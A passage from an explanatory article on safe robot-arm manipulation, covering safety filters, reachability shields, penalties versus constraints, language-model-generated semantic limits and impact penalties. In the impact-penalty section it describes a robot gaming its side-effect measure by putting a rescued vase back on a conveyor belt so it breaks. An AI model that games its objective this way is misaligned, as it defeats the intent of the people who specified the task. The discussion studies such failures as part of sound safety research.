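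Wilkinson and colleagues tested the filter on a real arm, using a version of π0.5 that had learned to put a banana in a bowl from 430 demonstrations, none with obstacles. On a cluttered table, the VLA alone finished the task but hit several objects. With the filter, it finished without hitting any. In another trial, a person and a ball repeatedly got in the way, and the arm completed the task twice while h stayed positive throughout. These trials are good evidence that the filter can run fast enough on a real robot, but there are too few of them to show how often it fails. An obstacle can also move too fast for the map to keep up or for the arm to get out of its way.

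The software removes the banana and the bowl from the map of obstacles because the robot couldn't grasp anything otherwise. The collision check therefore doesn't protect the objects the task involves. In the mug example, the arm would keep clear of the glass but could still knock over the mug.

### Knowing when it is too late

Someone has to find an h that suits the arm's motors. The distance to the glass alone may not be enough because, as *Human-AI Safety* (2024) points out, an action that breaks no limit now can make a later failure unavoidable.

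*Reachability filters* identify the states from which the robot can no longer avoid a failure. They use the same kind of safety value as ShieldVLA, but to override an already trained policy instead of training one. A common version, described in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025), runs the task policy while the value is positive and otherwise switches to a fallback policy that avoids failure where possible.

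Suppose that an arm heading straight for the glass can brake at 1 m/s² and can't swerve. If its speed is v, it needs v²/2 metres to stop, so the value is

value = distance − 0.10 − v²/2

At 0.40 m/s, the arm needs 8 centimetres to stop. It can continue at full speed until it is 18 centimetres from the glass, where the value reaches zero, and then must brake as hard as it can. The CBF with α at 2 would have slowed it to 0.16 m/s by that point.

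With reachability, the set of states with a value of zero or more is the largest possible safe set, so the filter never intervenes before it has to. But it then intervenes abruptly, and if the policy keeps heading for the glass, the arm may switch back and forth between the two controllers. Wang and colleagues note that this can make the arm's motion erratic, which is unlikely to reassure the person at the table. *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026) describes a gentler version that steers the task policy gradually as the robot approaches the boundary, with a setting for how strongly it intervenes.

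The calculation can also allow for things the robot doesn't control. *Safety filtering of robotic manipulation under environment uncertainty* (2025) describes one version as a game between the robot and an opponent who always chooses the worst disturbance. If the robot can stay safe against this opponent, it can stay safe under any disturbance within the assumed bounds.

The main obstacle is computation. The standard numerical method calculates the value on a grid of states. An arm with seven joints has seven joint angles and seven joint speeds, so a grid with only 10 values for each would have 100 trillion points, before including the glass or the person. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend grids for systems with few dimensions and neural networks for larger ones. But a learned value can be wrong, like the critic in ShieldVLA, and the filter then loses much of its appeal because its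 reliability again depends on a network that nobody can fully inspect.

### Stopping before a person arrives

The software can make sure that the robot can still avoid harm by checking a single escape, braking, which takes less computation than examining every possible one. *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm and Althoff, 2022) uses this idea in a *shield* for an arm working next to a person.

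Every 4 milliseconds, the software plans the arm's next short piece of motion and a complete stop to follow it. It calculates the space the arm would sweep through before coming to rest, and the space the person could reach in that time, assuming no part of their body moves faster than 2 m/s. If the two spaces don't overlap, the arm may carry out the next piece. If they do, it brakes, using the last stop that passed the check. The arm starts at rest, and each piece of motion it carries out comes with a checked stop, so it will be still before a person moving within that speed limit can touch it.

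For example, if the arm needs a fifth of a second to stop, someone's hand could travel 40 centimetres in that time. So the arm has to start braking when the hand is 40 centimetres from the space the arm is about to sweep through.

Thumm and Althoff tested the shield in simulation, using a recording of a person who walks up to a table and uses a wrench. They varied the person's position and timing slightly between runs. A robot that learned to reach random positions without the shield had a dangerous collision in about 20% of runs. With the shield it had none, and the final success rate was about 65% with or without it. Most of the failures seem to have been unavoidable, because the person was blocking the target. In about 10% of runs the person walked into the stationary arm, which the researchers count as safe.

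In a harder test, the person blocked the shortest path to the target. The shielded robot learned to go around, while the unshielded robot still collided in about 25% of runs late in training and never learned to reach the target. Each collision ended the run, so the unshielded robot probably had few chances to discover what lay beyond the person. Giving it a large penalty for collisions reportedly didn't help.

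The shield was active throughout training, so the robot never had a dangerous collision, even while learning. This is an important advantage over the Lagrangian method. It could let a robot learn near people, although Thumm and Althoff had not yet tried the shield on a real arm.

A rule that the arm must be still before any contact rules out handovers and slows close collaboration. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) therefore replaces it with a limit on energy. Under this method, called SARA shield, the arm may touch a person if it is moving slowly enough not to injure them.

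The permitted energy depends on the part of the body, the shape of the tool, and whether the arm could trap the person against a table or between two of its own links. A blunt tool may hit a hand with up to 0.49 joules but a face with only 0.11. For an arm with an effective mass of about 4.3 kilograms, as in one experiment, these limits correspond to speeds of roughly 0.48 and 0.23 m/s. For a sharp-edged tool, the limit for a hand is 0.375 joules if the hand can move away and 0.02 if it can't. The software uses the same predictions of where the arm and the person could be to check for possible trapping, and it applies the lower limit if it can't rule trapping out.

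To measure what safety costs, the researchers recorded six people doing five tasks, such as stacking blocks and driving screws, and simulated an arm working in the same space. They calculated how much of its planned motion the arm completed, compared with an arm that had no safety system:

| Method (blunt tool) | Share of motion completed |
|---|---|
| Stop whenever a person is within 1.17 m of the robot's base | 6.8% |
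| Stop at the last moment before contact becomes possible | 59.2% |
| SARA shield, always assuming that the arm could trap the person | 82.3% |
| SARA shield | 92.6% |

Thumm and colleagues consider all four methods provably safe under their assumptions, yet the first makes the arm almost useless and the last reduces its motion by only about 7%. So when a robot stops too often, the cause may be a crude check rather than an overly strict limit. On a real arm, SARA shield completed 93.7% of the motion, compared with 55.9% for stopping at the last moment. The researchers also had the arm strike a force sensor and a pendulum, and it stayed within the limits every time.

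The proof requires the system to locate the person to within a known error, which the researchers achieved with a motion-tracking system that few homes have. It also requires that the person not approach the robot faster than 1.6 m/s or deliberately move into a painful contact. A child who runs at the arm could do both. A designer who expects children can raise the assumed speed, but the arm will then slow down sooner.

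## Whether a large enough weight can replace a constraint

A filter needs accurate positions and a model of how the arm brakes, and constrained training needs a budget and a multiplier. A designer could do without these if a very large weight had the same effect. If the penalty for breaking a glass is large enough, the robot should never gain by breaking one.

A weight determines how much risk the robot will accept for a given gain. If breaking the glass subtracts 100 points and a shortcut adds 2, the robot takes the shortcut whenever the chance of breakage is below 2%. With a penalty of 1,000 points, it does so whenever the chance is below 0.2%. The robot will accept some risk at any finite weight. This isn't necessarily a flaw, because people also accept small risks to their glasses, and a constraint that limits the chance of breakage to 2% accepts some risk too. A weight can replace such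 a limit if some value of the weight makes the robot behave as the limit would.

### Three paths to the mug

Suppose the arm can choose between three paths, and the household will accept at most a 2% risk of a broken glass:

| Path | Time | Risk of breaking the glass |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 s | 8% |
| B | 9 s | 2% |
| C | 10 s | 0% |

The designer trains the robot to minimize time + w·risk, with risk in percentage points. Path A scores 4 + 8w, B scores 9 + 2w and C scores 10. A has the lowest score when w is below 0.75, and C has the lowest when w is above 0.75. B never has the lowest score, because it scores lower than C only if w is below 0.5 and lower than A only if w is above 0.83.

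A weighted sum can't select B because B lies above the straight line from A to C on a graph of time against risk. At a risk of 2%, the line passes through 8.5 seconds, and B takes 9. If B took 8 seconds, it would lie below the line, and any w between 0.67 and 1 would select it. A difference of one second on one path therefore determines whether a suitable weight exists. The designer can't tell which case applies without knowing the times and risks of the other paths.

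The two kinds of constraint also lead to different choices. Under a 2% limit on the risk of every run, the best choice is B. Under a 2% budget on expected risk, as in a CMDP, the best policy is to take A a quarter of the time and C otherwise, averaging 8.5 seconds. Either way the household loses two glasses per hundred mugs, so it would probably prefer the faster mixture. But if the risk were to somebody's hand, the person at the table during a run on path A would face an 8% risk.

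A designer can make the weight work by applying it only to risk above 2%. A then scores 4 + 6w, B scores 9 and C scores 10, so every w above 0.83 selects B. However, the designer has to state the limit to write this penalty. The software also needs an estimate of each path's risk, since nobody can tell from one broken glass whether the risk was 2% or 8%. This kind of penalty is easier to apply to a quantity that the robot can measure on every run. The closeness term in the mug reward already works this way, because it counts only the centimetres inside the margin.

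### Three arguments against fixed weights

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue in *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning* that a fixed weight is usually the wrong choice for a non-negotiable requirement.

They begin with the problem that path B illustrates, using an example in which the choices form a continuous range. The task is to choose x between 0 and π/2 so as to

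minimize cos(x), subject to sin(x) ≤ ε

As x grows, the cosine falls and the sine rises, much as moving the arm closer to the glass reduces time and raises risk. The best choice is the largest x that the limit allows, which is π/6 when ε is 0.5. The cosine there is 0.87.

Replacing the limit with a weight c changes the task to minimizing cos(x) + c·sin(x). This sum is 1 at x = 0 and c at x = π/2, and it forms an arch in between, so its minimum is always at one of the ends. If c is below 1, the minimum is at π/2, which violates the limit. If c is above 1, the minimum is at 0, which satisfies the limit by far more than necessary and has the worst possible cosine, so no weight gives π/6. The textbook multiplier for this problem is 0.58 when ε is 0.5, but with that weight, the sum is higher at π/6 than anywhere else in the range.

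Fixed weights fail in this example, and so does the standard Lagrangian method, the simplest way of adjusting them. It either oscillates around the solution or gets stuck at one end. Ramirez and colleagues had to damp the changes in the multiplier before the method found the right answer at every limit they tried.

Their second argument is that weights take many training runs to tune. They trained a small network to recognize handwritten digits while keeping at most about half of its connections. They needed seven complete training runs to find a weight that came within a percentage point of the target. However, all seven networks classified at least 99.9% of the training images correctly, so a poor weight did little harm to accuracy in this case.

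Using a weight had a larger drawback in another experiment, in which a simple classifier had to assign an average probability of at least 70% to one of two classes. None of the 20 weights tried, which ranged from 0 to 100, came within a percentage point of the target. A weight of 1 gave an average probability of 54%, and the next weight, 2.15, gave 75% but reduced accuracy to 74%. Fifteen of the same 20 values reached the target, with an accuracy of 84%, when they were used as step sizes for a multiplier instead.

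The multiplier settled at 1.83, between two of the weights they had tried, and they acknowledge that a finer search might have found a suitable weight. The multiplier's advantage was that it reached this value with almost any reasonable step size. That advantage may not carry over to robots, since the results in *SafeDojo* depended heavily on the multiplier's starting value.

The third argument is that constraints make it easier to hold manufacturers accountable. If a manufacturer raises its limit on breakages from 2% to 5%, others can see that it has relaxed a requirement and object. Lowering the weight on breakages looks like routine tuning, even if it has the same effect. This argument holds even when a suitable weight exists, but it mainly supports stating the limit openly. A company could still use weights if it published a maximum breakage rate, tuned the weights to meet it, and let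 anyone check the result.

Ramirez and colleagues limit their claim. They accept penalties for preferences and for stand-in measures without a clear threshold, which would probably include most measures of discomfort. They also accept penalties that apply only beyond a stated limit, such as the one that rescued path B. They concede that constrained training can be hard to get right, and that a model may meet a limit on its training data but break it elsewhere. None of their experiments involved a robot.

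### What changes if the robot can mix its choices

In the cosine example, the designer has to choose a single x. A robot can vary x between runs, which removes the arch. If it picks 0 half of the time and π/2 the other half, the sine averages 0.5, exactly the limit, and the cosine averages 0.5 instead of 0.87.

Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved a general result of this kind for CMDPs. To see what it means, suppose the robot on the three paths minimizes

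time + w·(risk − 2)

If a policy meets the 2% budget, the bracket is zero or negative, so the score is no higher than the policy's average time. The lowest possible score at any w is therefore a lower bound on the average time that the budget allows:

| w | Lowest score | Path |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 | A |
| 0.75 | 8.5 | A or C |
| 1 | 8 | C |

The highest of these bounds, over all values of w, is 8.5 seconds, which is also the average time of the best mixture of A and C. The difference between the highest bound and the best achievable result is the *duality gap*, which is zero here. If the robot had to take the same path every time, its best time would be 9 seconds, on path B, and the gap would be half a second.

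Paternain and colleagues show that the duality gap is zero in any CMDP where rewards are bounded and some policy keeps every cost strictly below its limit. Their proof uses how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there. For any two policies, any weighted average of their frequencies can be achieved by another policy. Expected reward and cost are weighted sums of these frequencies, so the best achievable reward is a concave function of the cost budget. The result also holds approximately for neural networks that can imitate any policy closely enough.

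Every budget then has a weight with a matching best score, but training with that weight may not produce a policy that meets the budget. At w = 0.75, path A, path C and every mixture of the two have the same score. Training could therefore produce the mixture that meets the budget, or a robot that always takes path A and breaks four times as many glasses as the household allowed. At every other weight, the robot always takes A or always takes C.

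*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows the same problem in a patrol task. A robot has to spend at least a third of its time in each of two rooms, and as much of the rest as possible in a hallway between them. It can stay in a room but not in the hallway. The best it can do is spend a third of its time in each place, which it achieves by choosing at random between its two available moves.

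Suppose the robot earns one point for each step in the hallway and a room's weight for each step in that room. If both weights are below 1, the robot returns to the hallway whenever it can and spends half its time there, so it can't spend a third of its time in each room. If one room's weight is above 1 and above the other's, the robot stays in that room forever. If both weights are exactly 1, every policy earns the same reward. The researchers expect such ties to be common. A weighted reward always has an optimal policy that is deterministic, while a constrained problem often requires a random one. A weight can make the random policy optimal only if it ties with the deterministic one.

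They solve this by making the multiplier an input to the policy and updating it while the robot is in use, so that it tracks how much risk the robot has already taken. On the three paths, suppose w starts at 0.70 and changes after each run by 0.05·(risk − 2). The robot takes path A, which raises w to 1.00. It then takes path C three times, which lowers w to 0.90, 0.80 and 0.70, and the cycle starts again.

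Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the long-run averages meet their limits with probability 1. They tested the method on a simulated robot that had to divide its time between four regions, and all 100 runs met the requirements. But the guarantee covers only the average, so the arm would still take an 8% risk on every fourth trip.

Penalties can represent other kinds of limit if the policy tracks the cost so far. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) describes a method that penalizes the robot once it exceeds its limit. It can handle a limit on the probability of exceeding a given cost, or on the average cost of the worst runs. As with path B, the designer has to build the limit into the penalty.

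The result also assumes that the robot faces one fixed set of probabilities. A designer may want the limit to hold over a range of them, for example because nobody knows exactly how slippery the table is. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives a small example in which this uncertainty creates a duality gap, which disappears when the range shrinks to a single value.

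### When a finite penalty is enough

Weights work much better when the acceptable risk is zero and the robot can achieve it. Any w above 0.75 selects the risk-free path C, so the designer doesn't need to find an exact value. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) shows how large such a penalty has to be.

They assume that nothing happens by chance and that a failure ends the task, after which the robot receives −C at every step forever. They also assume that once the robot is doomed to fail, as when the arm is moving too fast to stop before the glass, the failure follows within H steps. Each step's reward lies between r_min and r_max, and counts γ times as much as the reward one step earlier, where γ is slightly below 1. The best policy then never enters a doomed state if

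C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max

A robot that can no longer avoid a violation can collect at most r_max per step for H steps before it starts receiving −C. A robot that stays safe receives at least r_min per step forever. The formula gives the value of C above which the first robot's highest possible total is less than the second robot's lowest possible total.

For example, suppose rewards range from 0 to 1 per step and γ is 0.99. Receiving −C forever is then equivalent to a single penalty of 100·C at the moment of failure:

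| H | Smallest C | Equivalent single penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 0.11 | 11 |
| 100 steps | 1.7 | 173 |
| 500 steps | 151 | about 15,000 |

At 20 commands a second, 10 steps last half a second, which is plenty of time for a slow arm to stop. The penalty for hitting the glass can therefore be modest compared with the 100 points a perfect robot would collect in total. A failure that takes 25 seconds to develop needs a penalty more than a thousand times larger, because discounting reduces the weight of later penalties.

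*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) also shows that a finite penalty is enough if failure follows within a fixed time. The paper proves that the resulting policy collects as much task reward as any safe policy can, and that raising the penalty further doesn't change this. In theory, then, a designer who is unsure of the threshold can choose a very large penalty.

The threshold depends on the rest of the reward as well as the time to failure. Massiani and colleagues simulated a satellite that must reach a given orbit without crashing or drifting out of radio range. When the only reward was for reaching the orbit, any penalty above zero was enough. When they also rewarded the satellite for being near the right distance from the planet, whatever its speed, the necessary penalty rose to 111, because the satellite could earn that reward even when it was certain to crash.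 A reward for moving the gripper towards the mug has the same problem if the arm can earn it while moving too fast to avoid the glass.

The penalty must also be larger if the robot loses points while behaving safely. In the mug example, the arm loses a point for every second it waits. Suppose a person is blocking the way, and breaking the glass loses the arm 50 points but ends the run. If the wait would last more than 50 seconds, the arm scores better by breaking the glass. Discounting or a time limit caps the loss from waiting, so some finite penalty is enough, but the designer has to account for that loss when setting the penalty.

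Massiani and colleagues recommend penalizing the earliest event that makes failure unavoidable. A penalty for approaching the glass too fast to stop can be smaller than one for breaking it, because it applies earlier. But the designer then needs to know how quickly the arm can brake, which is much of the information a safety filter would need.

### Chance and imperfect learning

These proofs assume the arm can avoid failure with certainty. In a real kitchen, cameras misjudge distances and people move unexpectedly, so every trip may carry some risk. Massiani and colleagues expect their result to extend to disturbances the robot can always counteract. Where it can't, they expect penalties to make the policy worse, and they recommend a limit on risk instead. Thomas and colleagues outline a version for random outcomes, but its formula requires a condition that conflicts with one of their assumptions,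 so it doesn't provide a usable threshold.

A designer can still use a huge penalty to rule out all but very small risks. In the mug example, a penalty of 60,000 points makes the arm refuse any trip with a breakage risk above 0.01%. But the arm still gives up time to reduce risks below that level. Suppose one path takes 4 seconds with a risk of 0.009%, and another takes 7 seconds with a risk of 0.003%. They score 0.6 and 1.2, so the arm takes the slower one. A hard limit of 0.01% would allow both, and the arm would take the faster one, saving three seconds.

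Large penalties can also make learning harder. A neural network must estimate the points each action will yield, and if some outcomes carry a penalty of 60,000 points, a 1% error in their value is 600 points, far more than the difference between a fast delivery and a slow one. A single early accident can also outweigh everything else the robot has learned about reaching for the mug, and the robot may stop reaching for it, like the robot that never picked up the tofu.

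Thomas and colleagues saw a milder version of this with simulated walking and running robots. Larger penalties led to considerably fewer falls and other violations during training, but the robots took longer to learn to move quickly. With the penalty set by their formula, their method caused far fewer violations than several others, including some with a multiplier, and performed at least as well. The other methods did not learn a model of the robot's movements, which may explain part of the difference. But the same method with no penalty also caused more violations, so the penalty helped.

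Massiani and colleagues suggest using the smallest sufficient penalty, and mention methods that raise it gradually during training. They don't know whether a finite penalty still ensures safety when a neural network represents the policy. Their proof holds only if the estimated value of safe states doesn't depend on the penalty, but a network that learns about safe and unsafe states together can blur the boundary between them.

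### An experiment for manipulation

In theory, then, a penalty is the better choice when the arm can avoid the glass with certainty and only has to learn how. A constraint, or a penalty that starts at a stated limit, is better when some risk is unavoidable and the designer wants to cap it. Most tasks near people seem closer to the second case, but the proofs don't show how much this matters for a trained robot. The conflicting results of ContactRL and SafeVLA don't settle the question either, because both may reflect unequal tuning.

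A fairer test would compare a fixed weight, a penalty on risk above 2%, and a multiplier by training the same arm on the same simulated table with each. Each method would get the same number of training runs, including tuning runs. The researchers would announce the 2% limit beforehand and measure breakages and delivery times on new tables. With 5,000 test runs per policy, they could distinguish a breakage rate of 2% from one of 3%.

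They should also vary the two factors that matter most in theory, chance and the shape of the trade-off. They could add chance through errors in the glass's position. Without chance, a large enough weight should do as well as the multiplier. They could change the shape of the trade-off by moving obstacles so that the middle path takes 8 seconds instead of 9. If the robot has to keep to one path, a fixed weight should lead it to the middle path in the 8-second version but not in the 9-second version. If tuned weights met the limit just as reliably and quickly in all these conditions, the main remaining argument for constraints would be accountability.

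## Whether the harm can be stated in advance

People who favour learned trade-offs argue that no list of harms will be complete. A constraint covers only the harms that somebody listed and the robot can measure. A 2% limit on broken glasses, for example, requires the designer to know that there will be glasses. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), a technical report on one of Google DeepMind's robot models, calls the common-sense constraints of working around people "innumerable". A policy trained on many people's corrections might learn the reason behind them, so that an arm taught to keep water away from laptops also keeps it away from phones.

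A reward learned from people can also leave out laptops, and that omission is harder to find in a neural network than in a written list.

Language models have changed this argument because the list of limits no longer has to be finished before the robot leaves the factory. A model trained on text about coffee damaging keyboards can generate limits for the objects on a table just before the arm moves.

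### Water above a laptop

The limits in the mug example are mostly geometric, such as staying 10 centimetres from the glass. With a *semantic constraint*, the danger depends on what the objects are. A robot can safely carry a dry sponge over a laptop, but not a full cup. A filter that only prevents collisions would allow the cup, because it doesn't touch the laptop.

Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, built a safety filter for such cases. It works as follows:

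1. Software combines 50 to 200 colour and depth images into a map of the scene, in which every object has a label and a cloud of points.
2. For each object, the software asks a language model (GPT-4o) whether a particular position of the held object would be unsafe, such as above, under or around it. There are 12 such relationships. The software asks each question several times and takes the majority answer.
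3. It also asks whether the arm should be cautious near each object, and whether it may rotate what it is holding.
4. The software turns the answers into limits for a control barrier function (CBF).

The software turns the answer "above the laptop is unsafe" into a limit on position. It copies the laptop's points, moves the copies up beyond the arm's reach, and fits a smooth shape around both sets. The gripper may not enter the resulting column. If the answer is "be cautious", the filter lowers the speed at which the gripper may approach the column. In one demonstration, the permitted speed was a quarter of the usual one.

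Brunke and colleagues' system is built to enforce limits, but it treats the rule about spilling as a trade-off. They first write the rule as a limit on how far the gripper may turn. Because a strict limit could leave the filter with no permitted command, they replace it with a weighted penalty for turning. With the penalty on, the gripper's median rotation speed was 75% lower, but the cup can still tip if the command is strong enough.

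In the main test, a person steered a real arm by remote control, five times for each combination of scene and object. The table shows the share of time in which the arm broke at least one limit, for the combinations with a semantic constraint in which a collision filter was not enough:

| Scene | Held object | No filter | Collision filter | Semantic filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books | Cup of water | 70% | 65% | 0% |
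| Laptop and books | Cup of water | 59% | 42% | 0% |
| Laptop and books | Lit candle | 65% | 51% | 0% |
| Balloons and paper towel | Lit candle | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Balloons and paper towel | Knife | 49% | 31% | 0% |

The filter also worked with trained policies in a real kitchen, where it stopped the arm from putting a metal cup in a microwave and a pressurized spray can on a stove. In a small study of bottle carrying, operators completed 132 tasks an hour with the filter and 120 without it.

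Brunke and colleagues counted violations against the list of limits that their own system had generated. The zeros therefore show that the filter enforces the limits it receives, but not that those limits were right. If GPT-4o had overlooked the paper towel, the arm could have held the candle under it and still scored zero.

A separate test of the list is more informative. The researchers wrote down the correct answers for more than 50 constraints, including some for objects and scenes that they didn't use with the robot. When they asked GPT-4o for all the limits at once, it found 78% of the correct ones, and only 29% of the limits it proposed were correct. When they asked one question at a time, it found 99%, and 60% of its proposals were correct. The other 40% were unnecessary limits. The researchers had adjusted the wording of the questions until the answers were accurate enough on a validation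 set, so accuracy may be lower in other kitchens.

This is good evidence that a designer doesn't need to think of every pair of objects. But people still designed the form that the language model fills in, which has 12 spatial relationships and a yes-or-no field each for caution and rotation. A rule against handing hot coffee to a child doesn't fit into it. The labels also come from a fixed list of object categories, and an object that isn't on the list gets the closest label. If that label leaves out what makes the object dangerous, asking the language model about the label won't reveal the danger.

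### Telling a filter what to avoid

Brunke and colleagues translate words into shapes, and then use equations that an inspector can check. A neural network can also take the words directly. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, from August 2026, describes a reachability filter whose inputs are camera images and a sentence such as "avoid the milk box and the wine bottle". Such a filter overrides the policy when it estimates that a failure is about to become unavoidable.

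The researchers trained it in simulation on scenes with three objects: a milk box, a wine bottle and a black book. In each run, the instruction named one or two of them, and the arm was free to touch the rest. They compared the filter with an unfiltered controller that ignored the instruction, and with a version of the filter that received the exact position of every object:

| Task | Measure | No filter | Filter with cameras | Filter with exact positions |
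|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a block | Completed | 100% | 40% | 60% |
| | Hit a named object | 76% | 46% | 46% |
| Wiping a table | Dirt removed | 62% | 6% | 9% |
| | Hit a named object | 84% | 72% | 48% |

These are weak results for a safety filter. In the wiping task, the arm using cameras hit a named object in most runs and hardly cleaned anything. When it was given exact positions, it collided less often but still hit a named object in about half the runs, so perception errors explain only part of the problem.

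The filter did respond to the words, however. In another test, the controller steered the arm towards an object named in the instruction and, in a separate run, towards one that wasn't. In the block scenes, the arm touched the named object 26% of the time and the unnamed one 74% of the time, compared with 38% and 56% in the wiping scenes.

The researchers then repeated the test with a moka pot, a yellow book and a white box, none of which were in the filter's training data. In the block scenes, the arm now touched the named object 52% of the time and the other object 60% of the time. If they again used about 50 scenes, a gap of eight percentage points could easily be chance. In the wiping scenes the rates were 56% and 70%, so the gap shrank less, but the arm hit more of the objects it should have avoided. The researchers call this partial transfer, which seems fair for the wiping task but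 generous for the block task.

The moka pot is also a fairly easy case, because somebody named it in the instruction and the filter relies on a vision-language model whose training data probably included moka pots. The test shows how well the filter applies a familiar kind of rule to a newly named object, but not how well it handles harms that nobody mentioned.

### Limits inferred from what people avoid

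If people can't list the constraints, a robot might infer them from demonstrations. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2020) presents an early method for this. The method takes the task's reward as given and searches for the constraint that best explains why the demonstrators avoided high-reward paths.

Suppose the robot scores paths only by time. The direct path to the mug, which passes close to the glass, scores 6, the detour scores 4, and a longer way round the other side of the table scores 3. If the probability of each path grows exponentially with its score, as in the formula for comparisons, the predicted shares are 84% for the direct path, 11% for the detour and 4% for the long way. If ten people all take the detour, a ban on the direct path explains their choices better, because it raises the detour's predicted share from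 11% to 73%. The software therefore infers that passing close to the glass is forbidden. Unlike a weight learned from a push, this ban still holds when a fruit bowl lengthens the detour.

But the same reasoning also favours a ban on the long way round. That ban would raise the predicted share for the detour from 73% to 100%, which makes the ten demonstrations about 23 times as likely. Perhaps nobody took the long way because it takes longer. With only three demonstrations, there is a 39% chance that nobody would take it even without a ban. Forbidding something that no demonstrator did always makes the demonstrations more likely, so the software has to stop adding bans once the improvement falls below a threshold that the designer chooses.

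The method can also interpret a preference missing from the reward as a ban. If people take the detour because it is easier on the wrist, and the reward doesn't include wrist comfort, the robot will still infer that the space near the glass is off limits. More of the same demonstrations won't correct this, but varied ones might, such as some with the glass removed from the table.

A robot can infer unwritten limits from demonstrations, as long as the demonstrators had a reason to steer around something and the software can represent the region they avoided. If no demonstration took place near a laptop, the robot learns nothing about laptops.

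### Penalizing change itself

Amodei and colleagues suggested a way to cover harms that nobody has listed, which is to penalize the robot for changing its surroundings at all. The hope is that people have already arranged their homes as they like them, so most large changes are unwelcome. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, write such an *impact penalty* in a general form:

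reward = specified reward − λ · d(current state, baseline state)

The *baseline* is the state the robot's surroundings would be in if the robot had followed some harmless default behavior, usually doing nothing. The *deviation measure* d measures how far the actual state is from the baseline. The scale λ sets how much weight deviation gets relative to the task. All three are hard to choose.

The obvious baseline is the state that would have resulted if the robot had done nothing since the start. Measuring side effects against this baseline can give the robot a reason to undo its own work. In an example that Lindner and colleagues discuss, a robot earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls. The vase breaks in the baseline, so the robot puts it back on the belt after collecting the reward.

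A newer baseline is what would have happened if the robot had done nothing from the previous moment on. The robot then has no reason to put the vase back, but it also has no reason to prevent harm from its own earlier actions. Suppose it opens the front door on its way out, and the wind will knock over a vase unless it closes the door again. The robot receives the penalty for the vase when it opens the door, and closing the door doesn't remove that penalty. Doing nothing can also cause harm. If an arm freezes while pouring coffee, the cup overflows, so the baseline already includes the spill.

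A simple deviation measure would count the objects the robot has moved. Suppose that fetching the mug always moves two objects, the mug and its coaster, and that the direct path also breaks the glass. The direct path scores 6 − 3λ, the detour scores 4 − 2λ, and doing nothing scores 0. The arm breaks the glass if λ is below 2 and does nothing if λ is above 2. No value of λ makes the detour the best choice. If the detour were half a second faster, it would win for any λ between 1.5 and 2.25. But a designer who started at λ = 5 and kept halving it would miss that range, because the arm does nothing at 2.5 and breaks the glass at 1.25.

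Lindner and colleagues cite earlier work which found that the useful range of λ, the weight on the impact penalty, can be very small. They warn that lowering λ in fixed steps may skip that range, and add that λ can be read as the multiplier of an unstated constraint. An impact penalty therefore brings back the tuning problem and makes it worse. A designer can tune a weight on broken glass by watching whether glasses break, but λ is meant to prevent harms the designer hasn't thought of and so can't watch for.

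A better deviation measure makes λ easier to choose. *Relative reachability* measures how many states the robot could have reached from the baseline but can no longer reach. Moving a coaster hardly counts, because the robot can put it back, but breaking a glass counts because the robot cannot restore it. If the coaster and the mug count as 0 and the glass counts as 1, the direct path scores 6 − λ and the detour scores 4, so every λ above 2 protects the glass. A related measure, *attainable utility*, measures how well the robot could still achieve a range of other goals.

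Neither measure distinguishes the changes people mind from the ones they don't. Lindner and colleagues imagine a chemical plant whose controller pays a penalty for the mass of waste it releases. The controller may pick a reaction that produces a little waste, most of it toxic, over one that produces more waste that is harmless. Changing λ doesn't help, because the plant either shuts down or may still release toxic waste. To fix this, the designer has to write another list, this time of the substances that matter. Impact penalties also do little to address the third concern in the mug example, since an arm that startles someone may leave every object where it was.

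Lindner and colleagues suggest that the robot ask a person when the deviation is high. This seems the most promising use of these measures in a home. An unnecessary question is a minor inconvenience, so the threshold doesn't need to be precise, and the person can supply the judgement the formula lacks.

### A stated loss of time instead of a weight

In 2020, Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein proposed another method that avoids λ. As Lindner and colleagues describe it, the robot learns a separate reward that penalizes side effects, then minimizes those effects while staying close to the best possible performance on the task. The designer ranks the task first and states the *slack*, the amount of task performance the robot may give up.

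In the mug example, the best score is 6. With a slack of 2.5 points, the arm may choose any path that scores at least 3.5, and it takes the one with the fewest side effects, which is the detour, with a score of 4. A household can understand this setting as the extra time the arm may take to avoid damage, here up to two and a half seconds, and nobody has to decide how many seconds a broken glass is worth.

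Slack limits how much task performance the robot gives up to avoid side effects, but unlike a hard constraint, it doesn't limit the harm. When the fruit bowl lengthens the detour and lowers its score to 2, the detour falls outside the slack and the arm goes back to passing close to the glass. The arm will also use the full two and a half seconds to avoid nudging a coaster if that is the only side effect left to reduce. Slack therefore suits mild side effects, where people would accept a short delay but not a long one, and is a poor way to protect someone's hand. Because the robot has to learn what counts as a side effect, it can also miss harms that nobody showed it.

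### What models recognize as dangerous

The case for leaving harms off the list is much stronger if robots recognize danger by themselves. Lyu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ForesightSafety-VLA*, tested this in simulation with 66 scenes that have hazards built into them, such as hot cookware, fragile objects close by, and steps that are dangerous in the wrong order. They sorted every run by whether the robot finished the task and whether it crossed a safety limit:

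| Policy | Safe success | Unsafe success | Safe failure | Unsafe failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 42% | 6% | 37% | 15% |
| RDT | 30% | 10% | 34% | 26% |
| Diffusion Policy | 24% | 10% | 34% | 32% |
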